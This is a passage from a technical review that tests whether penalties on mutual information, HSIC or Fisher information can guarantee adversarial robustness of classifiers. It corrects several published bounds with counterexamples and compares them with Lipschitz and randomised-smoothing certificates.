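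The edge term is easy to bound for a function that returns one input coordinate. The function's slope is 1, and by Stein's identity this equals the coordinate's variance divided by $\sigma^2$, plus the edge term. No point in the ball is further than $R$ from the centre, so the variance of one coordinate is at most $R^2/d$. The edge term is therefore at least $1-R^2/(d\sigma^2)$, and it can be negligible only if $R^2$ is about $d\sigma^2$ or more. The largest colour images in the H-SPLID experiments have 150,528 coordinates, so $R$ would have to be about 388 standard deviations or more.

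This matters because the theorem's own assumptions already imply a bound without HSIC. The encoder moves the representation by at most $Lr$, and the last layer magnifies that movement by at most $B\sqrt{cs}$. Therefore, provided that the Lipschitz condition also covers the perturbed inputs,

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|_2 \le rLB\sqrt{cs}$$

for every input and every perturbation of length at most $r$. It is a worst-case bound, where the H-SPLID theorem offers only an average, and it has no remainder. If $f(0) = 0$, the main term of the theorem equals this simple bound multiplied by

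$$\frac{R^2}{\sigma^2K_{\mathcal F}K_{\mathcal G}}\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z_s)$$

If $R$ is large enough to make the edge term negligible and both constants are 1, HSIC would have to be below about 1/150,000 for the theorem to improve on it, even if the theorem's proof were correct.

The simple bound also shrinks with the number of salient coordinates, which supports one part of the H-SPLID argument. Cutting that number from 512 to 14, as in Miklautz and colleagues' best COCO model, would lower the bound by a factor of about six if nothing else changed. But training can also change $L$ and $B$. An encoder that concentrates the same information in fewer coordinates may respond more steeply to its input, or the last layer may use larger weights, and either could cancel the reduction.

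## What do the mutual-information theorems prove?

The HSIC theorems were meant to bound how far a classifier's output can move. Most theorems about mutual information instead bound how much information about the input or the label survives an attack. Such a bound doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a classifier can get every answer wrong even when all of that information survives.

One of the main results proves that a representation with too little information cannot support a robust classifier. Another guarantees robustness, but the guarantee comes from an extra penalty on local sensitivity. None of them shows that lowering $I(X;Z)$ makes an accurate classifier more robust. Logarithms below are natural, and information is in nats, unless the text gives bits.

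### The InfoBERT bound

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, apply the information bottleneck to language models. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who proposed HBaR.) The input $X$ is a sentence of $n$ words, and $Z$ is the list of vectors that the model's first layer assigns to them, so $Z_i = f(X_i)$. The attacker may replace words with others whose vectors are close by, as long as a person would still give the sentence the same label. With $X'$ and $Z'$ for the attacked sentence and its representation, the theorem is

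$$\begin{aligned}\big|I(Y;Z)-I(Y;Z')\big| \le B_0 &+ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[B_1N^{1/2}I(X_i;Z_i)^{1/2}+B_2N^{3/4}I(X_i;Z_i)^{1/4}\Big]\\ &+ \sum_{i=1}^n\Big[B_3N^{1/2}I(X'_i;Z'_i)^{1/2}+B_4N^{3/4}I(X'_i;Z'_i)^{1/4}\Big]\end{aligned}$$

It assumes that the layer is deterministic and that $Z$ has a finite number of possible values, $N$. The constants are:

- $B_0 = \log C$, where $C$ is the largest number of adversarial versions that any sentence has;
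- $B_1 = \sqrt n\, b\log(1/b)$ and $B_2 = n^{1/4}b$, where $b = 4\sqrt{2\log 2}$ divided by the probability of the rarest sentence;
- $B_3$ and $B_4$, which follow the same formulas for the attacked sentences.

The proof splits the change in label information into the change in the entropy of $Z$ and the change in the entropy of $Z$ given the label. $B_0$ bounds the first change. The other terms arise because, when $I(X;Z)$ is small, knowing $Z$ barely alters the probabilities of the sentences.

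The proof has two mistakes. First, $B_1$ and $B_3$ are negative because $b$ is always above 4.7, and the proof multiplies an inequality by a negative number without reversing it. Dropping the terms in $B_1$ and $B_3$ fixes this. Second, $B_0$ covers only increases in entropy. If two equally likely sentences share a single adversarial version, then $C = 1$ and $B_0 = 0$, but the attack lowers the entropy by $\log 2$. $B_0$ must also depend on how many clean sentences can share one adversarial version.

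The repaired bound is correct but far too large to be useful. Suppose the representation only sorts 100,000 equally likely sentences into two equal groups. The term in $B_2$ is then at least 720,000 nats, while the left side can't exceed $\log 3 \approx 1.10$ for a task with three labels. $B_0$ alone is also too large, because $\log C$ can reach 6.9 if each of ten words has two possible substitutes.

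A much simpler argument gives a better bound. A representation can't contain more information about the label than about the input, either before or after the attack, and therefore

$$\big|I(Y;Z)-I(Y;Z')\big| \le \max\big\{I(X;Z),\, I(X';Z')\big\}$$

This bound has no constants and is never larger than the repaired InfoBERT bound. It also shows that a small $I(X;Z)$ limits how much label information an attack can destroy because the representation contains little to begin with. A representation that fully determines one of three equally common labels must have $I(X;Z) \ge \log 3$, and at that point the bound allows the largest possible gap. Both bounds are therefore uninformative until compression starts to remove information about the label.

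The gap in label information is also a poor measure of robustness. InfoBERT interprets $I(Y;Z)$ and $I(Y;Z')$ as the model's performance on clean and attacked data. But in the swapped two-feature problem, where the label is the sign of $x_2$, an attacker with radius 1 can reverse that sign for every input. The reversed sign still contains 1 bit about the label, so the gap is zero even though accuracy falls from 100% to 0%.

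The same can happen with sentences. The attack preserves the label a person would give, so if every word has its own vector, the attacked representation still determines the label. The gap is then zero even if the later layers misclassify every attacked sentence.

The theorem also concerns a different quantity from the one that training lowers. The layer is deterministic, so training can't change $I(X_i;Z_i)$ as long as every word has its own vector. In practice, InfoBERT treats each vector as the centre of a Gaussian with fixed variance. Its penalty then falls when the vectors of different words move closer together, so unlike the theorem's mutual information, it depends on the vectors' scale.

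### A floor on adversarial risk

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, start from the opposite concern, that an attack may destroy information the classifier needs. They define representation vulnerability as the largest loss of mutual information that an attacker can cause:

$$\mathrm{RV}_r(f) = \sup_{X'}\big[I(X;f(X)) - I(X';f(X'))\big]$$

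Here $X'$ ranges over every distribution of inputs that the attacker can produce by moving each input by at most $r$.

This measure distinguishes the two classifiers in the first toy problem, which have thresholds at 0 and 0.9. Each classifier's answer contains 1 bit of information about the input. At $r = 0.2$, the attacker can move the input at 1 below the 0.9 threshold, so that only a quarter of the answers are "plus". The information falls to 0.81 bits, which makes the vulnerability 0.19 bits. No input can cross the threshold at 0, so that classifier's vulnerability is zero.

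The main theorem concerns adversarial risk, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. If all the labels in the set $\mathcal Y$ are equally common, then whatever layers $g$ follow the representation,

$$\text{adversarial risk} \ge 1 - \frac{I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_r(f) + \log 2}{\log|\mathcal Y|}$$

The difference $I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_r(f)$ is the worst-case information, meaning what remains after the most destructive attack. The inequality follows from three facts:

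1. The adversarial risk is at least the ordinary error rate on any distribution that the attacker can produce, including the one that minimises the information.
2. On that distribution, $Z'$ contains no more information about the label than about the input.
3. By Fano's inequality, nobody can guess one of $|\mathcal Y|$ equally common labels with accuracy above $(I+\log 2)/\log|\mathcal Y|$ from a variable that contains $I$ nats about it.

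With ten classes, $I(X;Z) = 2.30$ and a vulnerability of 1, the floor is $1 - (2.30 - 1 + 0.69)/2.30 \approx 0.13$. No classifier built on that representation can have a robust accuracy above 87%. The floor depends only on the worst-case information:

| $I(X;Z)$ | Vulnerability | Worst-case information | Floor on adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
| 2.30 | 1 | 1.3 | 0.13 |
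| 2.00 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.26 |
| 1.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| 2.30 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | None |

If the vulnerability stays at 1 while a penalty lowers $I(X;Z)$ from 2.30 to 1.50, the lower bound on adversarial risk rises from 0.13 to 0.48. An adversarial risk of 10% is possible only if the worst-case information is at least 1.38 nats. This is why Zhu and colleagues train representations to maximise the worst-case information, which seems to be the opposite of penalising dependence.

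The two aims are compatible as long as the penalty removes only information that the attacker could have destroyed. A representation that records exactly the label, and that no allowed perturbation can alter, has $I(X;Z) = 2.30$ and a vulnerability of zero, and it suits both methods. Compressing a representation from 10 nats to 2.30 could produce this ideal case or the one with a vulnerability of 2, where the floor is 0.57. We can't tell which from the value of $I(X;Z)$ or from the penalty.

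A low floor, however, does not guarantee robustness. A representation could describe each image's background in great detail that no attack can disturb, yet contain nothing about which of the ten classes the image shows. Its worst-case information would be high, so the theorem would set no floor, but even the best possible classifier would have a risk of 90%. With only two classes, the theorem never sets a floor above zero, because the $\log 2$ in the numerator already equals the denominator.

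Zhang, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2024) make this mistake when they restate the theorem in *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory*, writing that a smaller vulnerability lowers the bound on risk, "which means better adversarial robustness". They also leave out the condition that labels are equally common, without which the inequality is false. Suppose 99% of images belong to one of ten classes and the representation is constant. The formula gives a lower bound on risk of 70%, but a classifier that always names the common class has a risk of 1%.

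Zhu and colleagues estimated the worst-case information in the final class scores of several CIFAR-10 networks. For ordinary networks it was close to zero, so the theorem limits their robust accuracy to about 30% ($\log 2/\log 10$), the lowest ceiling it can give for ten classes. Their measured robust accuracy was near zero. An adversarially trained DenseNet had 1.08 nats, which gives a ceiling of 77.0%, while the robust accuracy of such networks was around 50%.

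These ceilings are doubtful. The estimator trains another network to tell matching pairs of inputs and representations from mismatched ones, so it misses any dependence that this network fails to detect. On clean images, the estimates for ordinary networks were at most 1.25 nats. By Fano's inequality, that would limit their clean accuracy to 84%, yet even the small network in the same experiments reached 86.3%. If the worst-case estimates are also too low, the ceilings are too low as well.

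The adversarially trained networks had higher mutual-information estimates on clean images, up to 1.75 nats. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the compression argument, although the estimates may depend more on how easy the information is to detect than on how much there is.

### Two Gaussian classes

For one simple family of problems, Zhu and colleagues prove a result in the direction that a defence needs. Each of two equally common classes follows a Gaussian distribution, with opposite centres and the same covariance, and the representation is the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates. Let $G$ be the accuracy that the best classifier built on this representation loses under attack, and let $H_2(p)$ be the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. For $G$ up to 1/2,

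$$1 - H_2\big(\tfrac12 - \tfrac G2\big) \le \mathrm{RV}_r(f) \le 1 - H_2\big(\tfrac12 - G\big)$$

The paper prints the two limits in reverse order, which is impossible for any $G$ above zero because the lower limit would exceed the upper one. The order given here follows from the paper's proof once a missing factor of 1/2 is restored. The left inequality implies that the loss is small when vulnerability is low. For example, if the vulnerability is 0.12 bits, the loss is at most about 40 percentage points.

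Mutual information can't provide such a guarantee even here, because the sign is equally likely to be plus or minus whatever the weights are, so it always has exactly 1 bit about the input. For example, let the centres be $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, with independent coordinates of variance 2 and 0.2, and let the attacker move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1.1:

| Representation | $I(X;Z)$ | $I(Y;Z)$ | Vulnerability | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack |
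|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of $x_1 + 10x_2$ | 1 bit | 0.92 bits | 0.19 bits | 99.0% | 49.5% |
| Sign of $x_1 + x_2$ | 1 bit | 0.57 bits | 0.10 bits | 91.1% | 61.8% |

The second representation is more robust, but the first scores better on the information bottleneck objective for every positive weight on the label term. This is because both have the same mutual information with the input, while the first has more with the label.

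### Adding a penalty on local sensitivity

Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019), in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*, study the same mixture of classes. They point out that mutual information doesn't change if someone squeezes the inputs along one direction. Squeezing makes an attack in that direction easier, since a fixed distance now covers more of the data's variation, but the bottleneck still selects the same features. They therefore add a term that does change, the Fisher information:

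$$\Phi(Z|X) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\nabla_x \log p(Z|X)\big\|_2^2\Big]$$

It measures how quickly the distribution of a noisy representation changes as the input moves. The full objective is to minimise

$$-I(Y;Z) + \gamma\, I(X;Z) + \beta\,\Phi(Z|X)$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are positive weights. An alternative version replaces both mutual-information terms with the mean squared error of the best prediction of $Y$ from $Z$.

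If $Z = AX + \epsilon$ with standard Gaussian noise $\epsilon$, the Fisher information is the sum of the squared entries of $A$, so penalising it is ordinary weight decay. Reversible transformations of $Z$ do not change the Fisher information, so shrinking the activations after the noise is added does not lower the penalty. Shrinking them beforehand does lower it, but the noise then hides more of the signal.

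In the mixture above, limiting the Fisher information to 1 makes $x_1 + 2.5x_2$ the best weighted sum. Its sign is 97.4% accurate without an attack and 61.7% under attack. The penalty thus gives nearly all the robustness of $x_1 + x_2$ while losing much less ordinary accuracy.

Pensia and colleagues also prove that low Fisher information implies low mutual information. For a standard normal input, their inequality is

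$$I(X;Z) \le \tfrac12\log\big(1+\Phi(Z|X)\big)$$

Although making a representation insensitive compresses it, compressing it need not make it insensitive. The sine wave from the HSIC analysis is a counterexample. Let $Z = \sin(kX) + \epsilon$. The sine has a variance of at most 1/2, so $I(X;Z)$ is at most $\tfrac12\log 1.5 \approx 0.20$ nats for every $k$. The Fisher information, however, is about $k^2/2$, which is 50 at $k = 10$ and 5,000 at $k = 100$.

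### The Gaussian solution

If $X$ and $Y$ are jointly Gaussian, the best representation under either objective is a linear function of the input plus Gaussian noise. The survey *On the Information Bottleneck Problems* (2020) notes that the plain bottleneck also has a Gaussian solution. The Fisher penalty therefore changes which directions the representation keeps and how strongly, but not its linear-Gaussian form.

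The version based on squared error has an explicit solution when the input coordinates are independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$. Pensia and colleagues compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma_{xy}\Sigma_{yx}$, where $\Sigma_{xy}$ is the table of covariances between the coordinates of $X$ and $Y$. Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the input space and equals the squared covariance between that direction and the target. The representation keeps a direction only if $\lambda_i > \beta$, and its signal-to-noise ratio is then

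$$d_i = \sqrt{\lambda_i/\beta} - 1$$

Applying the formula separately to two inputs with different spreads shows the role of covariance. Suppose the target has variance 1, a wide input has standard deviation 5 and a correlation of 0.8 with the target, and a narrow input has standard deviation 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9. Their covariances with the target are then 4 and 0.45. The robust bottleneck drops the narrow input once $\beta$ reaches 0.20, but keeps the wide one until $\beta$ reaches 16.

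Which inputs the plain bottleneck keeps depends only on their correlation with $Y$. In Tishby and colleagues' form, where $\beta$ multiplies $I(Y;Z)$, it keeps an input if $\beta$ exceeds 1 divided by the squared correlation. That threshold is 1.23 for the narrow input and 1.56 for the wide one, so increasing compression drops the wide input first. The Fisher penalty corrects the preference for fragile features seen in the swapped problem, because it depends on how far an attacker must move the input.

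### What the Fisher guarantee leaves out

Pensia and colleagues turn the Fisher information into a lower bound on how often predictions stay the same under attack. Their classifier gives the answer that is most likely over the representation's noise. An input's margin is the difference between the probabilities of the top two answers. For Euclidean distance $r$ and any $\eta > 0$,

$$\Pr\big(\text{no attack changes the prediction}\big) \ge \Pr\big(\text{margin} > \sqrt\eta\big) - \frac{r^2\,\Phi(Z|X) + o(r^2)}{\eta}$$

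The proof shows that a small change to the input changes the distribution of $Z$ only slightly, too little to reverse a prediction with a large margin. An intermediate lemma states that the size of this change is the same whichever direction the input moves. In more than one dimension, the lemma should give only an upper bound, because some input coordinates may not affect $Z$ at all. The guarantee still holds because the proof requires only the upper bound.

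Unlike Theorem 2 for HBaR, this inequality allows a different perturbation for every input. It does not contain $I(X;Z)$. If the margin exceeds 0.5 for 95% of inputs, the Fisher information is 4 and $r = 0.1$, then at least $0.95 - 0.16 = 79\%$ of predictions stay the same, provided the remainder is negligible.

The remainder can be the largest part, however. In the first toy problem, let the representation be a noisy answer that is "plus" with probability

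$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-300(x-0.9)}}$$

The answer is almost certain at all four inputs, and the Fisher information is only about $2\times10^{-9}$. An attacker can still reverse the answer by moving the input from 1 to 0.8. This is because the Fisher information measures sensitivity to tiny changes around the inputs that actually occur, and the steep part of the curve lies a short distance away from them. Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection in general terms, and their worst-case measure detects the weakness.

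For a binary representation like this one, the Fisher information at an input is the squared size of the weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "plus". Training can lower it by making answers nearly certain, which can also make the gradient of the loss vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined. Attacks used to evaluate a network trained this way therefore need to allow for gradient obfuscation.

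### Information between the perturbation and the output

Darabi, Jayasuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing 3D Robotic Vision Robustness by Minimizing Adversarial Mutual Information*, penalise a different kind of dependence. They work with classifiers for three-dimensional sensor data and train them on perturbed inputs, with a penalty on the mutual information between the perturbation $\delta$ and the classifier's output under attack, $\hat Y'$. Their claim is that

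$$\text{increase in error rate} \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 I(\delta;\hat Y')}$$

If this were true, a classifier whose output was independent of the perturbation would lose no accuracy under attack. The argument begins with Pinsker's inequality, which correctly bounds the average difference between the distribution of attacked outputs for one particular perturbation and the distribution of attacked outputs overall. Darabi and colleagues then use the same bound for the difference between the attacked and clean error rates, even though it doesn't involve clean outputs.

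Applying the same perturbation to every input gives a counterexample to the claimed bound. A constant has no mutual information with anything, so the bound is zero. But in the first toy problem, subtracting 0.2 from every input makes the classifier with a threshold of 0.9 misclassify a quarter of them.

The argument would still fail if it replaced the overall distribution of attacked outputs with that of the clean ones. If "plus" and "minus" are equally common and an attack swaps every one of them, the distribution of outputs stays the same while every correct answer becomes wrong. A valid bound would have to compare outputs together with their labels.

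## Can low average dependence ever guarantee robustness?

Low dependence alone cannot guarantee robustness. Every measure of dependence between $X$ and $Z$ uses inputs drawn from the data distribution, but an attacker can choose inputs that this distribution almost never produces, so neither a better proof nor a different measure would provide a guarantee. A guarantee needs an assumption about how the network behaves near the data, and the assumptions that work usually make the dependence penalty unnecessary.

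### Two classifiers with identical dependence

In the first toy problem, the input is −3, −1, 1 or 3 and the label is its sign. Consider two representations, each followed by a rule that answers "plus" when $Z$ is positive:

$$f_1(x) = x, \qquad f_2(x) = x\cos(10\pi x)$$

The cosine equals 1 at all four inputs, so the representations agree on every input the data can produce. A shift of 0.1 changes the cosine to −1 and reverses the second classifier's prediction.

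| Quantity | $f_1(x) = x$ | $f_2(x) = x\cos(10\pi x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $I(X;Z)$ | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| $\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$, any kernels | Same | Same |
| Slope at each of the four inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Accuracy, no attack | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy at $r = 0.2$ | 100% | 0% |

As with the thresholds at 0 and 0.9, the joint distribution of $X$ and $Z$ is the same in both cases, and so is every measure of dependence. The label term and the ordinary training loss also match. If both layers add the same noise, the VIB and CEB penalties match too, and the Fisher information is equal because the slopes are. A theorem that used only these quantities would have to give both classifiers the same guarantee, which could only be 0% because nothing higher is true of the second classifier.

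The result would change little if a few inputs fell in the gaps between the four points, as real inputs might. Suppose that with probability 0.0001 the input comes from anywhere between −4 and 4, and otherwise it is one of the original four. With kernels between 0 and 1, the two HSIC values can then differ by at most 0.0008. The first classifier still has at least 99.99% robust accuracy, and the second has at most 0.01%.

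This construction shows that a theorem can't rule out such networks, but it doesn't show that training produces them. *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders* (Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence that something similar happens in practice. It studies variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a noisy representation and then reconstruct the image from it. A VAE has the same compression penalty as VIB, but it learns to reconstruct images instead of predicting labels.

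In a small discrete example, the VAE's objective can be written as a table with one row per possible input, each weighted by how often that input occurs in the data. Inputs that never occur have zero weight, so the encoder's behaviour on them depends entirely on its random initialisation. Real networks are more constrained, because they process all inputs with the same weights and a change at one input affects others.

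Their experiment with faces suggests that this weight sharing gives little protection. They trained a VAE on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, froze its encoder and trained linear classifiers for 17 attributes such as baldness and eyeglasses. Accuracy on clean images ranged from 71.4% to 97.8%. Under PGD with 100 steps, 10 restarts and a radius of 0.1, it was 0% for all 17.

They then trained a "smooth encoder" by using an attack to find a nearby image with a very different representation and penalising the difference between the two representations. Robust accuracy rose to 86.5% for baldness and 33.0% for eyeglasses, but only to 1.1% for smiling. When they chose the nearby images at random, the improvement was limited. The gains therefore came largely from a form of adversarial training applied to the encoder.

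Korshunova and colleagues make the same point about bottleneck classifiers. The VIB and CEB losses do not penalise misclassifying a perturbed input, so the decision boundaries can lie anywhere between the training images.

### Averages and margins

Mutual information is an average over inputs:

$$I(X;Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|X)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\big]$$

An input that occurs once in 10,000 draws can have a divergence of at most $\log 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats, because its own representation is part of $p(z)$. It therefore adds less than 0.001 nats to the average, however unusual that representation is. The average can be low even if there are many such inputs. Robust accuracy is also an average, so a few fragile inputs barely lower it. They matter more if the attacker can choose which image to start from.

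Suppose a theorem did limit how far an attacker can move the output on average. The label would still be safe only if the output started far enough from the decision boundary. For a two-class classifier that answers with the sign of $h(x)$, the attacker has to move the output by at least $|h(x)|$. Let $c$ be the average, over inputs, of the largest change the attacker can cause. Then for any $t > 0$,

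$$\text{share of answers the attacker can change} \le \Pr\big(|h(X)| \le t\big) + \frac{c}{t}$$

If $c = 0.05$ and the output is more than 0.5 from zero for 98% of inputs, the attacker can change at most $2\% + 10\% = 12\%$ of the answers. If the outputs are only 0.05 from zero, the same value of $c$ guarantees nothing. Dividing all the outputs by ten would lower $c$ to 0.005, but it would shrink the margins by the same factor and so would not improve robustness. HBaR's Theorem 2 doesn't limit $c$, because it applies the same perturbation to every input.

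### How much dependence a useful classifier needs

A penalty also can't push mutual information very low without making the classifier useless. For ten equally common classes and an accuracy $a$ of at least 10%, the full form of Fano's inequality gives

$$I(X;Z) \ge a\log\frac{a}{0.1} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{0.9}$$

in nats. An accuracy of 95% requires at least 1.99 nats, or 2.88 bits.

To see what this implies for a bound on sensitivity, we need a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. It ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions that never overlap. Pinsker's inequality limits the average distance between the representation of one input and the overall distribution of representations:

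$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{TV}\big(p(z|X),\,p(z)\big)\big] \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 I(X;Z)}$$

At 1.99 nats, the right side is 0.999. Since no distance can exceed 1, the bound says almost nothing. The table shows the best bound that Pinsker's inequality could give at several accuracies, along with the smallest average distance that is compatible with each accuracy:

| Accuracy | Least $I(X;Z)$, nats | Pinsker bound at that value | Least possible average distance |
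|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 1.36 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 95% | 1.99 | 0.999 | 0.85 |

The last column is derived as follows. Someone who guesses among ten equally common classes without seeing the representation is right 10% of the time. Seeing the representation can raise accuracy by at most the average distance, so 95% accuracy requires a distance of at least 0.85.

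A tighter inequality can't help much. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) lists two alternatives to Pinsker's inequality that are tighter at large divergences. At 1.99 nats, they lower the bound from 0.999 to 0.90. The Pinsker bound falls to 0.1 only if mutual information is at most 0.02 nats, and no classifier built on such a representation could be more than about 17% accurate.

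HSIC has no comparable minimum, but the sine wave with almost no HSIC was extremely easy to attack, so a very low HSIC isn't reassuring either.

The underlying problem is that dependence compares an input's representation with the average over all inputs, while robustness requires it to be close to the representations of neighbouring inputs. A good classifier needs representations to be far from the average, since the representation of a cat picture should not look like an average of all ten classes.

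CEB avoids part of this conflict because it penalises $I(X;Z|Y)$, which can be zero in a perfectly accurate classifier. But $I(X;Z|Y)$ still depends only on inputs from the data, so it has the same value for the two classifiers with $f_1$ and $f_2$.

### Re-encoding the input

Mutual information also ignores which inputs are close together. For any reversible function $\psi$,

$$I(\psi(X);Z) = I(X;Z)$$

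Suppose an input is one of 16 equally likely brightness levels, numbered 0 to 15, and an attacker can move it by one level. One classifier outputs whether the level is 8 or more, and another outputs whether it is odd. Let the correct label for each classifier be its output on the clean input. Both outputs contain 1 bit of information about the input, and renumbering the levels so that the even ones come first would turn the second classifier into the first. But the attacker can change the first classifier's output only at levels 7 and 8, which leaves it with 87.5% robust accuracy. The attacker can change the second classifier's output at every level.

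With a Gaussian kernel on the levels, HSIC is higher for the first classifier, so the HSIC penalty favours the second, fragile one, as it did in the swapped problem.

Re-encoding the representation leaves mutual information unchanged too. Multiplying a noisy representation by 1,000 makes every perturbation move it 1,000 times as far, but $I(X;Z)$ stays the same. Mutual information therefore can't limit how far a representation moves. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because the next layer can undo the scaling. Zhu and colleagues consider insensitivity to scale an advantage, since otherwise anyone could make a representation look more robust by dividing it by a large constant. A useful measure should be unaffected by the scale of $Z$ but depend on distances in $X$, because those distances define what the attacker may do.

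### Comparing an input with its neighbours

The distance between the distributions of $Z$ at $x$ and at $x+\delta$ has both properties. Pinot and colleagues build their 2021 analysis on this kind of comparison. They study classifiers whose answers are random, and call one robust if a perturbation within the radius never changes the distribution of its answers by more than $\varepsilon$ in total variation. The condition applies at every possible input, including those that never occur in the data. It leads directly to

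$$\text{adversarial risk} \le \text{ordinary risk} + \varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds because a wrong answer is an event, and the perturbation can't change the probability of any event by more than $\varepsilon$. It applies even if the perturbation differs for every input, requires no assumptions about the data and has no remainder term. It is useful only if the ordinary risk is low, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has $\varepsilon = 0$ even if that answer is often wrong.

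If the classifier reports its most likely answer instead of sampling one, the margin matters again. An attacker can lower that answer's probability by at most $\varepsilon$ and raise the runner-up's by at most $\varepsilon$, so the answer can't change if the gap between them is more than $2\varepsilon$.

Adding Gaussian noise to the input is a simple way to obtain such a bound. With standard deviation $\sigma$ and perturbations of Euclidean length at most $r$,

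$$\varepsilon = 2\Phi\Big(\frac{r}{2\sigma}\Big) - 1$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. The layers after the noise can't increase this distance, however steep they are. For $\sigma = 0.5$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.08 at a radius of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.68 at 1. Pinot and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier with over 82% clean accuracy and a guaranteed 45% at a radius of 0.5. Their pixel values run from −1 to 1, so this radius corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

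VIB and CEB add their noise in a hidden layer, so the guarantee depends on the layers before it. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound that grows with the furthest an attacker can move the signal before noise is added. CEB's noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the attacker can move the centre of the cloud by at most 0.1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.04, but if the attacker can move it by 5, $\varepsilon$ is 0.99 and the guarantee is almost empty. The CEB penalty pulls the centres for training images towards their class means, but it doesn't limit how far a centre moves when an attacker alters an image. Fischer and Alemi also switch off the noise at test time, which removes even this guarantee.

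The 2019 paper reports measured accuracies that look better than its guarantees. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 on the input, a CIFAR-10 network had 58.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 45.6% for adversarial training. But the network without noise still had 38.4% accuracy under the same attack, which suggests that the attack was weak. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who averaged over many more than their 80 noise draws would do better, though the guarantees would still hold against that attacker.

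### Lipschitz bounds and randomised smoothing

A deterministic network can have a robustness guarantee if its Lipschitz constant is known. Suppose the gap between the scores of the top two classes changes by at most $L$ times the distance the input moves. An attacker must close this gap to change the answer, so no perturbation shorter than the gap divided by $L$ can succeed. For example, if the gap is 2 and $L$ is 4, the certified radius is 0.5.

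Such a bound separates the two toy classifiers, because $f_1$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1, while $f_2$ has slopes steeper than 30 close to the input at 1. In large networks, it is hard to keep the constant small without losing accuracy, and to compute a reasonably tight bound on it. Recent work builds a limit on the constant into the architecture. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends this approach to models with billions of parameters. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) combines random internal noise with a network whose constant is at most 2.

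Randomised smoothing needs no special architecture. It classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the probabilities of the two most common answers under Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that no perturbation of Euclidean length below

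$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer, whatever the original classifier is.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains this formula as another Lipschitz bound. After smoothing, $\Phi^{-1}$ of any class's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ times the distance the input moves. The attacker can lower $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ and raise $\Phi^{-1}(p_B)$ no faster than that, so closing the gap takes a distance of at least $R$. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the certified radius is 0.64, while the condition based on $2\varepsilon$ certifies only 0.52 for the same classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that their radius is the largest that can be certified when only the two probabilities are known.

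Smoothing also distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$, which no dependence measure does. At the input 1, with $\sigma = 0.5$, the classifier built on $f_1$ labels 97.7% of noisy copies "plus", and its certified radius is exactly 1, the distance to its decision boundary. The classifier built on $f_2$ labels almost exactly half of them "plus", so its certified radius is close to zero. Smoothing detects this weakness because it runs the classifier on inputs that never occur in the data.

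The guarantees have a cost in accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet were:

| Euclidean radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The original classifier must also be accurate on noisy images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for attacks with limited total pixel change. At a limit of 0.5, smoothing with uniform noise certified 69.8% of images when training included noise, but 10.2%, about chance, when it didn't.

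Certification is also slow. According to *LipNeXt*, it takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually kept below 0.1%. The method in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing* reduces the computation nearly tenfold.

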